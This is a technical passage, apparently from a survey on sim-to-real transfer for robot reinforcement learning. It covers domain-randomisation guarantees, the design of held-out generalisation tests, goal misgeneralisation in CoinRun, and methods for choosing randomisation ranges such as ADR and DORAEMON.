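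The bounds are much weaker for large families of simulators. Going from 10 simulators to 100 multiplies the bound in Theorem 1 by at least 1,000 and the one in Theorem 2 by at least 32. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) criticises this growth and studies distributions fitted to real data instead.

Smoothness is also necessary. In another example from Chen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2 per step. A second action gives 1 in one of the 4H + 5 training simulators and less than 1/4 in the others. Averaged over all the simulators, trying the second action even once loses more reward than that one simulator could make up, so the trained policy never tries it. If the real system matches that simulator, the policy gets half the reward it could, even though it was trained on an exact copy of the system.

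### From the average simulator to the real one

Randomised training optimises an average, while the guarantee concerns one particular system. A short lemma connects the two:

1. Suppose that some policy has a shortfall of at most C in every simulator. Its average shortfall is then at most C.
2. The trained policy has the highest average return. The best achievable return in each simulator does not depend on the policy, so the trained policy also has the lowest average shortfall, which is at most C.
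3. No shortfall is negative, so the simulators within distance ε of the real system contribute at most C to this average. They have total probability ν, and their own average shortfall is therefore at most C/ν.
4. At least one of these nearby simulators has a shortfall no greater than C/ν. If the shortfall changes by at most L per unit of distance, moving from that simulator to the real system adds at most Lε.

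The result is

sim-to-real value gap ≤ C/ν + Lε

Chen and colleagues state the same bound but assume smoothness only for the trained policy's return. Their proof compares the return in each simulator with the best return on the real system, but step 3 requires a comparison with the best return in that simulator, so the best return must also vary smoothly. If the best return and the policy's return can each change by at most L per unit of distance, the last term becomes 2Lε.

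When the family is finite and the real system is one of its M equally likely simulators, ν = 1/M and ε = 0. The gap is therefore at most MC, which is the reweighting bound with w = M.

To obtain C, Chen and colleagues construct a policy that identifies its environment. For separated simulators, the policy takes two candidate simulators, goes to the state and action where their predictions differ most, and tries that action repeatedly. It discards the less likely candidate and repeats the process until one is left, then follows the optimal policy for that simulator. The trained policy need not behave this way, because the lemma only requires that such a policy exists.

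### The guarantee for the sliding block

For the block, distance is the difference in friction, and the tolerance ε is 0.05. If the real friction is 0.6, the nearby simulators have friction between 0.55 and 0.65. They make up 0.1/0.5 = 0.20 of a training range from 0.5 to 1.0, and 0.1/0.8 = 0.125 of a range from 0.2 to 1.0.

The trained policy's mean squared error can replace C, because steps 3 and 4 use only the average shortfall. This error is 0.039 for the narrow range, where the best push is k = 0.693, and 0.191 for the wide range, where the best push is k = 0.402. L is the steepest slope of the squared error within the tolerance.

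| Real friction | Training range | ν | Guaranteed squared error | Actual squared error | Actual miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.16 m too far |
| 0.6 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.125 | 1.56 | 0.11 | 0.33 m short |
| 0.3 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 0 | None | 1.72 | 1.31 m too far |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.125 | 1.92 | 0.12 | 0.34 m too far |

Widening the training range provides a guarantee at 0.3, where there was none, but the guarantee doesn't show how much the robot improves there. It only limits the error to 1.92, which is more than the narrowly trained robot's actual error of 1.72. Wider training also doubles the error at 0.6.

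The guarantee is more useful if the robot gets 100 pushes per episode, with the block returned to the start each time. The first slide reveals the friction, so every later push can be exact. In the first row of the table, the limit of 0.26 would then apply to all 100 pushes combined. There is still no guarantee for a floor with friction 0.3 if the policy was trained on friction from 0.5 to 1.0. The first push on that floor sends the block 2.31 m, further than any first push in training, and nothing in training determines what the policy does next.

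ν can become tiny when a simulator randomises many settings. If it randomises ten settings independently and each has a 0.20 chance of being close enough to the real value, ν is about one in ten million, so the bound C/ν is about ten million times C. A bound that large is useless in practice, even though the policy may transfer well.

### Which assumptions real robots break

The least realistic assumption is that the real system belongs to the simulator family. Sometimes it fails because the training range excludes the true parameter value. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) gives a case in which training draws a mass between 0.5 and 1.5 while the true value is 2.0. A wider range would fix that, but it would not add effects missing from the simulator, such as play in the gears or the friction that rises with speed in the earlier block example.

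The diameter assumption also fails whenever a robot can do something irreversible. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a controller to swing up a pendulum mounted on a motorised cart. The controller worked in simulation, but on the real cart it switched the motor almost instantly between −10 and 10 volts and within two seconds broke a plastic wheel, which no sequence of its actions could repair. The assumption is more reasonable for an arm that moves freely and cannot damage anything.

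Smoothness fails near a threshold. A foot that grips at a friction coefficient of 0.50 may slip at 0.45, so a small change in the setting causes a large change in return, and the Lipschitz constant L is very large.

Training is also inexact, which loosens the bound. If the trained policy's average return is η below the optimum, step 2 of the lemma gives C + η instead of C, and the bound becomes (C + η)/ν + Lε. At ν = 0.125, each unit of training error adds eight units to the bound.

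The theorems also assume a finite set of actions, whereas a motor accepts any voltage in a range. Xu and Tran write that, to their knowledge, all bounds for randomised training share this restriction. For linear systems, however, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) allow continuous actions in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, and prove that the excess cost falls as 1/N, where N is the number of experiments on the real system. They still assume that the real system belongs to the model family, and because their method uses real data, it is domain adaptation.

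### Real systems outside the simulator family

Some recent theory no longer requires any simulator to match reality. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that the simulated and real transitions differ by at most ε_sim in total variation. Direct transfer can then achieve a return within order ε_sim of the best real return, but in general it can't efficiently get closer. To improve on this, the paper transfers exploratory policies from simulation and uses them to continue learning on the real robot, so the method is no longer zero-shot.

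As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, seek a zero-shot guarantee for safety. Unsafe events carry a cost, and the expected total cost must stay within a budget. They prove that

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL_C/(1 − γ) · average mismatch

where γ is the discount factor and L_C limits how fast the expected future cost changes between states. The mismatch is the Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real next states, the least average distance needed to turn one distribution into the other. The average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. At γ = 0.99, the formula multiplies the mismatch by 99L_C.

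Ordinary randomised training lacks this protection even when every simulator is close to reality. In an example from As and colleagues, the only state that gives reward also incurs a cost. With a mismatch of 0.01, one action reaches that state 51% of the time in every simulator, exactly the permitted rate, but 52% of the time in reality. The other action reaches it 50% of the time in simulation and 51% in reality. Training picks the first action because it yields more reward, and the real system then exceeds the permitted rate. The excess is small, but it rules out a general safety guarantee based on closeness alone.

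SPiDR adds a penalty to the simulated cost. If the penalty is at least as large as the worst mismatch term, any policy that stays within the budget in simulation also does so in reality. Calculating that mismatch requires real data, so SPiDR estimates it from how much the randomised simulators' predictions of the next state differ. As and colleagues report that their policies met the safety limits on two real robots without further training. However, if every simulator omits the same effect, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and the penalty will be too small.

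Knowing what the simulator leaves out can make a guarantee possible. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) considers policies trained on a simplified model and transferred to the full system, where an inner controller follows the policy's commands. It bounds the loss of safety over a fixed number of steps. The bound depends on how well the inner controller tracks those commands and how abruptly they change. An engineer can compensate by setting a stricter safety limit in the simplified model. The paper tests the result on a simulated quadrotor.

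A designer can also measure a simple mathematical model's error against a more detailed simulator. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) uses samples from a noisy simulator to bound how far the simple model's prediction may be from the simulator's average. The bound is given for each state and command, with a stated level of confidence. Because it compares two models, it carries over to a real robot only if the detailed simulator is accurate.

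Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, allow the dynamics to change in any way. They study imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's recorded actions. If the expert visits entirely different states in the test environment, even unlimited training recordings do not determine what the expert would do there. Their policy therefore compares its next action with those of several other policies that also fit the recordings, and stops at the first disagreement. They prove that it rarely stops in the training environment and that, in the test environment, it does almost as well as the expert until it stops.

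The guarantee requires recordings of the states the expert visits in the test environment, but not of its actions there. It also excludes any cost after the policy stops, and it doesn't limit how often the policy stops in the test environment. That may suit a car that can pull over, but a two-legged robot that stops mid-stride will probably fall.

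## Building held-out tests that measure domain generalisation

The assumptions behind the guarantees above often fail on real robots, so most of the evidence about a policy has to come from tests. A test of domain generalisation needs environments that differ from the training ones in a known way. The designers also can't use the test scores to make any decisions about the policy.

### Dividing up the contexts

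The designer first chooses which factors to vary, using a shift statement like the one for the walking robot, and then holds out some of their values and combinations. The table gives an invented plan for a robot that carries loads over slippery ground.

| Set | Ground friction | Added load | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.5 to 1.2 | 0 to 8 kg, but at most 6 kg where friction is below 0.7 | Updating the policy |
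| Fresh draws | Same as training | Same as training | Measuring sampling error |
| Validation, slippery | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 6 kg | Choosing settings |
| Validation, heavy | 0.7 to 1.2 | 8 to 10 kg | Choosing settings |
| Test, slippery | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 6 kg | Final score |
| Test, heavy | 0.7 to 1.2 | 10 to 14 kg | Final score |
| Test, new combination | 0.5 to 0.7 | 6 to 8 kg | Final score |

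The drop in performance from the training contexts to fresh contexts drawn from the same distribution estimates the sampling error, and the further drop to the test contexts estimates the effect of the distribution shift.

Holding out random seeds, as in Procgen's standard protocol, only tests an agent on new levels from the training distribution. To create a distribution shift, the designer has to change the level generator's settings.

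Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, test on tasks from within the training range and on tasks from outside it. In their running tasks, a multiplier between 0.5 and 2.0 sets the target speed in both training and testing, with 100 values used for the test. In their navigation tasks, goals and obstacles lie near the centre during training and near the edge in the 100 test tasks. Only the navigation tasks test domain generalisation, and they label the two kinds of test separately.

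### Choosing a policy without using the test

Developers have to choose settings that training does not determine, such as the network size, the learning rate and when to stop. Training return is a poor basis for these choices. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) compared seven variants of PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used training algorithm, on five simulated control tasks. The policies were tested under three kinds of noise and under altered physics, such as a heavier body. In 18 of the 20 combinations of task and change, the variants with higher training returns tended to have lower test scores.

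Most of these correlations are weak evidence individually. With seven points, a correlation must be stronger than about 0.75 to pass the usual 5% significance test. Only three of the 20 are, and none of those involves altered physics. Still, the results give almost no support for picking the variant with the highest training return. Zhao and colleagues also tracked PPO on a simulated walker and found that its test score at first rose with its training return, then fell as training continued.

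Choosing a policy's settings by test score would void the claim of zero-shot generalisation. The block-pushing robot trained on friction from 0.5 to 1.0 learned the push k = 0.693. Suppose an engineer tries scaling every push by 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 on a test floor with friction 0.3. Scaling by 0.4 gives k = 0.277, and the block stops at 0.92 m, 8 cm short of the 1 m target. The engineer could report this as the result on a floor that the robot never trained on. On a rubber floor with friction 1.2, however, the adjusted robot pushes the block only 0.23 m, while the original would have pushed it 0.58 m. The engineer has in effect measured the test floor's friction and put the result into the policy, which is domain adaptation.

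Picking the setting with the best test score also favours lucky results. Suppose 20 settings all have a true success rate of 50% and the team tests each in 100 episodes. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will be about 59% on average.

The validation sets avoid both problems because they contain a shift but share no contexts with the final test. They work best when they change the same components as the test, since a method that copes with slippery ground may fail with a tilted camera. The team fixes the policy, the metrics and the number of episodes, then runs the final test once. If the team changes the policy after seeing the result, those test contexts become validation contexts, and it needs new ones to support its next claim.

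### Sweeps, reference scores and intervals

Once the policy is final, the team can find where it starts to fail by increasing one factor at a time while keeping the others at their training settings. A single test average doesn't show this. Zhao and colleagues ran these sweeps on the simulated walker and found that it was more sensitive to changes in mass than to wind. They summarised each sweep as the area under the curve of return against the size of the change. This is convenient when nobody knows how large the real change will be, but a policy whose return declines steadily can have the same area as one whose return stays high and then drops sharply.

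Sweeps also don't test combined changes. In the earlier example, the fixed push misses by 0.39 m when friction or gravity alone falls to 0.5, and by 1.77 m when both do. The plan above therefore tests a combination separately.

The report should give the training return, the test return and the gap between them, with both returns measured on the finished policy using the same procedure. Returns recorded during learning are not a good substitute. The walker's return was about 3,130 during ordinary training but about 3,700 when Zhao and colleagues tested it in the same noise-free simulator, probably because policies act partly at random while they learn. Using the training return from the learning curve would have understated the gap by about 600 points.

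A policy can perform badly and still have no gap between its training and test returns. For example, a robot that never pushes the block misses by 1 m on every floor, so its gap is zero. The test return is easier to interpret alongside two reference scores, a low one from a policy that acts at random or ignores the task and a high one from a policy trained directly in the test contexts. If the policy trained in the test contexts also fails, those contexts may be very hard.

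The intervals should cover both training seeds and test contexts. If S separately trained policies each run E episodes in each of C contexts, the standard error of the mean score is roughly given by

SE² ≈ σ²_seed/S + σ²_context/C + σ²_episode/(S·C·E)

where the three σ terms measure the variation between trained policies, between contexts and between repeated episodes. (The formula ignores the possibility that different policies find different contexts hard.) Running more episodes reduces only the last term. Zhao and colleagues trained 12 policies for each setting and ran each one 20 times per test condition, but those 240 episodes still represent only 12 training runs.

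A bootstrap gives an interval without the formula. It repeatedly draws seeds and contexts with replacement, recalculates the average each time and takes the middle 95% of those averages. For the gap, each policy's training and test scores should be resampled as a pair, because a policy that learned well will often score higher on both.

### TAPE: changing only the hidden rule

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) presents a benchmark that changes only the transition dynamics. The environment is a row of 32 cells, each containing 0 or 1. At every step the agent flips one cell, and then all the cells update at once. A cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns a new value to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The agent sees the row and the time but not the rule, and it succeeds if the whole row is 0 at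 any point within 32 steps.

Each training episode uses a rule drawn from the training set, and the test uses 30 rules outside that set. Pan trained 20 copies of each agent for 200,000 steps and averaged the last three evaluations instead of picking the best one, so test scores did not influence the choice of checkpoint.

| Agent | Success on training rules | Success on held-out rules | Drop in points | Share of success lost |
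|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with randomisation | 6.9% | 4.0% | 2.9 | 42% |
| World model that plans in imagination | 6.2% | 3.6% | 2.6 | 42% |
| Network that infers the rule from recent steps | 7.4% | 4.8% | 2.6 | 35% |
| Explicit belief tracking | 27.3% | 20.2% | 7.2 | 26% |

The belief tracker assigns a probability to every rule on a list and updates the probabilities after each step. It favours actions that bring the row closer to the goal or help to identify the rule. Ranking the agents by gap would put it last, because its drop in percentage points is the largest in the table, yet it has the highest test success and loses the smallest share of its training success. The tracker also starts with more information than the other agents, because it is given the way cells update and a list of candidate rules. Pan tried a list of the training rules and a full list. With the full list, the test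 rule is among the candidates from the start.

The drops reflect the difficulty of the held-out rules as well as their novelty. Pan's selection method spread these rules widely across the range of behaviours, and 22 of the 30 were chaotic, meaning that they produce irregular patterns. A planner that was given the true rule solved one of two stable rules, one of six periodic rules and none of the 22 chaotic ones, with a single episode per rule. Zero successes in 22 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%, but other runs also suggest that chaotic rules are hard. Pan trained agents on one chaotic rule and tested them on that same rule, so novelty could not explain a failure, and they never succeeded on either of the two rules tried.

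A change in the mix of rules could produce the whole drop. Suppose a policy solves 15% of episodes on stable and periodic rules and none on chaotic ones, whether or not it has seen the rule before. If 54% of the training rules were chaotic, it would score 6.9% in training. On the test, where 22 of the 30 rules are chaotic, it would score 4.0%. Both scores match the results for PPO with randomisation, but the 15% and 54% are invented.

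The planner is also unreliable as an upper reference. It tries 512 random sequences of eight actions before each move and reached 18.7% in Pan's main evaluation, less than the belief tracker, which isn't told the rule. On a shorter row of 16 cells, the planner solved two chaotic rules in 10% and 5% of episodes, while a separate network trained on each rule solved them in about 95%. A fairer test would use the same proportions of stable, periodic and chaotic rules in training and testing, report each type separately, and include agents trained on the test rules.

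Pan's intervals are narrow (3.8% to 4.2% for PPO with randomisation on the held-out rules), but they cover only the variation between training runs. In the extreme case where a policy always solves 4% of rules and never solves the rest, a random sample of 30 rules has a standard error of 3.6 points. Claims about other rules are therefore much less certain than you would expect from the width of the interval. The benchmark's distance measure adds little, because in the main results it equals one minus the success rate. The two could be equal only if almost every failed row ended with all its cells wrong, but in the single-rule runs, failures on chaotic rules ended with about half their cells wrong.

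### Rankings that change with the shift

A method that outperforms others under one kind of shift can do much worse than them under another. Wibowo and colleagues regrouped published results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark of visual changes, by the component that changed. The table shows success rates for three methods on Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, at the harder setting of each change.

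| Method | Training, approximate | New colours (initial state) | Moving background and light (dynamics) | New camera view (observation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE-G | 86% | 60% | 56% | 16% |
| SGQN | 89% | 32% | 32% | 51% |
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% | 1% | 22% |

PIE-G is clearly ahead when the scene changes, and SGQN when the camera moves. VRL3 has the highest training score but fails almost completely when the colours or the background change. Its score stays at 0% from the easier colour setting to the harder one, which Wibowo and colleagues rightly call persistent poor performance rather than robustness. They estimated the training scores from published graphs, but the change in ranking does not depend on those estimates.

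They also ran their own experiment in a small grid world, changing one component after 250 episodes while three algorithms continued to learn. DQN recovered best from a change in dynamics, the change that harmed PPO most. Because the algorithms were still learning, these results are evidence about adaptation, and they come from only five runs per condition.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) applies the same idea to robot foundation models, large networks trained on data from many robots and tasks. Most of these models learn by copying demonstrations instead of from rewards, but testing them poses the same problem. The benchmark builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which a robot arm follows written instructions, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. It adds 22 static shifts, which are in place before the episode starts (such as a basket in a new position), and 20 runtime shifts,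 which occur during the episode (such as a basket that moves while the arm is reaching for it).

The benchmark tests 17 policies on eight tasks. Without shifts, their success rates range from 63.8% to 98.5%. Static shifts lower each policy's average by 25 to 42 percentage points, and runtime shifts lower it by 17 to 33. The policies' ranking also changes. FastWAM has a higher success rate than π0.5 under normal conditions (97.8% versus 93.3%) but a lower one under static shifts (55.9% versus 66.7%). π0 has the smallest static drop, 25.1 points, but its average success under those shifts is the second lowest, at 38.6%.

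One static shift in how the robot executes its actions reduces the success rate of 15 of the 17 policies to 5% or less. The other two still succeed in 72% and 87% of episodes, which shows that the shifted tasks are possible and provides an upper reference that TAPE lacks.

Results under combined shifts are harder to interpret. Five policies succeed in at least 69.6% of episodes under each of two static shifts alone, but in only 9.2% to 12.9% when both occur together. If the two shifts caused failures independently, the combined success rates would be above 60%. However, a policy that always solved one of the eight tasks and never the others would score 12.5%, which is close to all five results. The combination may therefore be nearly impossible on most of the tasks. The benchmark's human reviewers checked 1,648 task variants for feasibility, but each variant contained only one shift.

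*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also reports results for π0.5 after extra training on shifted versions of eight other tasks, with ten recordings per task. Average success on the test tasks, across five families of shift, rises from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of this gain comes from one family, obstacles in the arm's path, where success rises from 19.8% to 96.3%. Under camera changes, success rises only from 8.1% to 20.8%. The extra training covers the same five families as the test, so the experiment shows that a policy can apply practice with a known kind of shift to another task, but it does not test unfamiliar kinds of shift.

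### When the skill transfers but the goal does not

A policy can remain skilful in a new environment and still do the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The policy behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal that produced the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but produces different behaviour in the test.

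The best-known experiment in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" uses CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent crosses a level full of obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Only the coin gives reward. It was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, but at a random reachable place in the test. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

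Langosco and colleagues counted capability failures, where the agent dies or gets stuck, separately from cases where it pursues the wrong goal by passing the coin and reaching the end. An average return would mix the two. They also estimated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it by accident, since the coin often lies on the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a policy that ignored the coin still collected it 55.5% of the time, and the standard agent collected it about 59% of the time, only 3.6 points more. The replication suggests that this small difference may come from avoiding hazards, so the 59% success rate may not be evidence of partial generalisation.

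More tests can narrow down which proxy the agent learned. "Move right" and "go to the end wall" produce the same behaviour in ordinary levels, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. A proxy can depend on quantities as well as positions. In another game, agents earned reward for opening chests and needed one key for each. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agents made detours to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

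*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which levels can expose goal misgeneralisation. A level distinguishes the proxy goal from the intended goal by a margin C if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best return on the intended goal. If every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal, the level does not distinguish them.

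Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, that a fraction α of training levels and β of test levels distinguish the goals, and that the remaining levels do not. Consider a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly and, wherever the goals differ, does so in the way that is worst for the intended goal. It loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on the distinguishing ones, so

loss in training ≤ α

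loss in the test > β · C

With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, the policy is within 0.01 of the best possible training return but loses more than 0.9 in the test. Ordinary training stops at a nearly optimal policy, so it may well settle on this one. On fresh levels from the training distribution, the policy's average loss would also be at most 0.01. Even in a test with new scenery or harder obstacles, it would appear to generalise well if the coin stayed at the end.

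The same reasoning suggests adding distinguishing levels to training. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. The share of distinguishing levels required depends on the task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents with ordinary randomisation in three maze games, two of which needed about 10% distinguishing levels and the third about 1%. Some of their test levels had no solution, so they used the performance of agents trained only on distinguishing levels as the upper reference.

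A designer can build a held-out test by listing everything that always accompanied the reward in training, then separating each item from the goal in turn. If a delivery robot's simulated drop-off point was always next to a charging dock in training, the test should place them apart and record which one the robot goes to. A proxy the designer did not think of can still go undetected, because the test levels may never separate it from the goal.

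## Choosing the range of simulated conditions to train on

Domain randomisation, which randomly varies simulator settings such as friction, mass and delays during training, is the standard way to prepare a policy for conditions that a single simulator would miss. The engineer has to decide how far each setting may vary. The range may exclude the real robot's values if it is too narrow, and the policy may become overcautious or fail to learn at all if it is too wide.

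### How domain randomisation works

The engineer lists the settings to vary and gives each one a distribution. Together they define a distribution p_φ(c) over contexts, where φ stands for its adjustable parameters, such as the lower and upper limits of each range. Training then repeats three steps:

1. The simulator draws a context c from p_φ and applies its settings.
2. The policy runs for one episode without seeing c.
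3. After a batch of episodes, a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO updates the policy.

The objective is J(π, p_φ), the average return over simulated contexts drawn from p_φ. It doesn't include the real robot, so the engineer's knowledge of that robot has to be built into p_φ.

The simplest method is to draw each setting independently from a uniform range. *CLOT* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to follow a remote operator's movements, draws all its settings this way. In other work, some settings are chosen from a list. In *Push the Limit*, half of the training terrain is rough ground, a fifth is wavy, and the rest slopes up or down.

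The engineer also decides when the simulator redraws each setting. The examples below come from *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a two-wheeled robot that raced down a mountain-bike trail in Zurich, and *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026), which recommends ranges for a 27-gram quadcopter.

| Redrawn | Setting | Range |
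|---|---|---|
| Once, when the simulation starts | Mass of the bicycle robot | 0.9 to 1.1 times normal |
| Every episode | Motor lag of the drone | 5 to 50 ms |
| Every 2 to 12 seconds | Push on the bicycle robot | Changes its velocity by up to 0.6 m/s in each direction |
| Every control step | Gyroscope noise on the drone | Standard deviation of 0.05 rad/s |

If a setting is drawn only at the start of training, the policy sees a finite number of values for it. The bicycle robot's main training ran 4,096 simulated copies in parallel, and each copy kept the same mass throughout, so the policy practised with 4,096 masses however long it trained.

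How often a simulated sensor error changes affects what the policy can learn. If the error is independent at every step, averaging 25 readings cuts it to a fifth. Averaging does not reduce an offset that lasts the whole episode, such as the error from a real camera mounted 1 cm too far left. Tayal therefore recommends adding both step-by-step noise and an offset that stays constant within each episode.

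Settings can also depend on each other. Static friction resists the start of sliding, and dynamic friction resists sliding already under way. The dynamic coefficient should not exceed the static one. Jenelten and colleagues found that their simulation software drew the two independently from 0.5 to 1.2 and lowered dynamic friction to the static value whenever it came out higher. Because the ranges were equal, this happened in half of all draws, giving those simulated floors identical coefficients. They instead drew dynamic friction first, then drew static friction from the range between that value and 1.2.

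Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that implausible combinations of physical parameters can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. For example, if a simulated robot is heavy but has the inertia of a light one, training would reward movements that no real robot could use.

### Where the method came from

Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions using only rendered images with varied textures and lighting, then flew it in real buildings. Tobin and co-workers (2017) applied the idea to locating objects for a robot arm and popularised the name "domain randomization". Both projects varied appearance. Peng and co-workers (2018) instead varied the dynamics and gave the policy a memory. In *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) say that policies with memory perform better than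 those without.

### What a wider range costs

For the block-pushing robot, the wider training range considered earlier lowered the best push setting from k = 0.693 to k = 0.402. The table shows where the block stops relative to the 1 m mark.

| Test friction | Trained on 0.5 to 1.0 | Trained on 0.2 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.31 m too far | 0.34 m too far |
| 0.55 | 0.26 m too far | 0.27 m short |
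| 0.75 | 0.08 m short | 0.46 m short |
| 1.0 | 0.31 m short | 0.60 m short |

Training on the wide range helps on floors with friction below about 0.55 and hurts on all the others. Slippery floors have a large influence on the training average because the block can overshoot by any distance but can never stop more than 1 m short. The average therefore favours a gentle push, even though most floors in the wide range would need a harder one.

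Whether the wider range is worthwhile depends on how common slippery floors are. If every real floor has a friction of either 0.3 or 0.75, the wide range gives a lower mean squared error when at least 12% of floors are slippery. An engineer who expects only 1% of floors to be slippery should keep the narrow range, unless a single long slide would be dangerous. The theoretical bound C/ν also gets weaker as the range widens.

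In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) trained policies for TOCABI, a 180 cm humanoid robot weighing about 100 kg, using three sets of ranges. The error was lowest with ranges of intermediate width. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between the commanded and actual forward speed.

| | Narrow | Reference | Wide |
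|---|---|---|---|
| Link mass, times normal | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Motor torque constant | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% |
| Delay | 0 to 5 ms | 0 to 10 ms | 0 to 15 ms |
| Forward-speed error | 0.345 m/s | 0.201 m/s | 0.265 m/s |

Sideways speed and turning barely changed between the three. The reference error is identical to the one Cha and colleagues report for an unmodified robot in MuJoCo, a different simulator from the one used for training, so the comparison probably measures transfer between two simulators, with no hardware involved. That would also explain why the narrow range did worst on an unmodified robot, since even that robot behaves a little differently in another physics engine.

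The ranking is weak evidence, because results for the reference ranges vary a lot within the same paper. In a second test, also in MuJoCo with normal settings and a command of 0.8 m/s, policies trained on those ranges averaged only 0.42 m/s. Root-mean-square error cannot be smaller than the average shortfall, so it was at least 0.38 m/s, which is worse than all three figures in the table. The experiment also widened many settings at once, so it cannot show which ones caused the difference.

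### Letting the range grow automatically

Tuning dozens of ranges by hand is slow. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the process at OpenAI. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation, starts with one simulated environment and widens each range while the policy keeps succeeding:

1. Set both limits of every range to a single calibrated value.
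2. Pick one setting at random and fix it at its lower or upper limit. Draw the other settings from their current ranges.
3. Run the policy and store its number of successes in a list for that limit.
4. When the list is long enough, take the average and empty the list. If the average is above a high threshold, move the limit outward by a fixed step. If it is below a low threshold, move the limit inward.
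5. Between these tests, run ordinary training episodes with every setting drawn from its current range.

The limits can move in both directions, so a range that grows too fast can shrink again. Each setting's upper and lower limits move separately, so the range for friction, for example, can extend further downward than upward. Akkaya and colleagues track the overall width with an entropy measure, which is the average logarithm of the ranges' widths when values are sampled uniformly.

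The task was to solve a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. Existing software chose the moves, so the policy only had to carry them out by turning the top face or flipping the cube over. The policy had a recurrent memory, so it could adjust to the hand and cube during an episode. Training used 64 GPUs and 920 machines with 32 CPU cores each. Over several months, the policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

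The policy then controlled the real hand without any training on it. In its announcement, OpenAI reported success rates of 60% for scrambles that took 15 face rotations to undo and 20% for the hardest, which took 26. In some experiments, sensors built into the cube measured the angles of its faces, so the policy did not rely on cameras alone.

Calibrating the simulator contributed to the success, as did random variation. Before training, Akkaya and colleagues sent the same commands to the real and simulated hands and adjusted the simulator until the joint movements matched more closely. They found that this calibration, together with a better model of the linked finger joints, improved performance significantly. Because the simulator was calibrated to measurements of the real hand, the project was partly domain adaptation.

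Widening the range gradually during training may also help the policy learn. Tiboni and colleagues note that in the OpenAI experiments, this gave better results than training on a fixed range from the start, probably because the policy masters an easy version of the task before training on harder ones a few at a time.

### Widening the range until success falls too low

One drawback of OpenAI's method is that each test informs only one limit of one setting. According to Tiboni and colleagues, these tests took up half of the training time in the original implementation. Their own method, DORAEMON, adjusts every distribution at once using ordinary training episodes. It needs a definition of success, such as stopping a box within 3 cm of a target, and then solves

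maximise H(p_φ) subject to P(success) ≥ α

H is entropy, which is larger when the contexts are more varied. P(success) is the policy's success rate on contexts drawn from p_φ, and α is the lowest rate the engineer will accept. Each round has four steps:

1. The policy trains on contexts from the current distribution, and the algorithm records which episodes succeeded.
2. To estimate the success rate under a proposed distribution, the algorithm reweights those episodes. A context that would be twice as likely under the proposal counts twice.
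3. The algorithm picks the proposal with the highest entropy that keeps the estimated success rate at α or above. A limit on how much the distribution may change in one round keeps the estimate reasonably reliable.
4. If the success rate has already fallen below α, the algorithm first looks for a nearby distribution on which the policy succeeds more often, even if that distribution is narrower.

Tiboni and colleagues used α = 0.5 in all their experiments. A higher value keeps the distribution narrower. In a test on a simulated hopping robot, policies trained with α = 0.5 generalised well.

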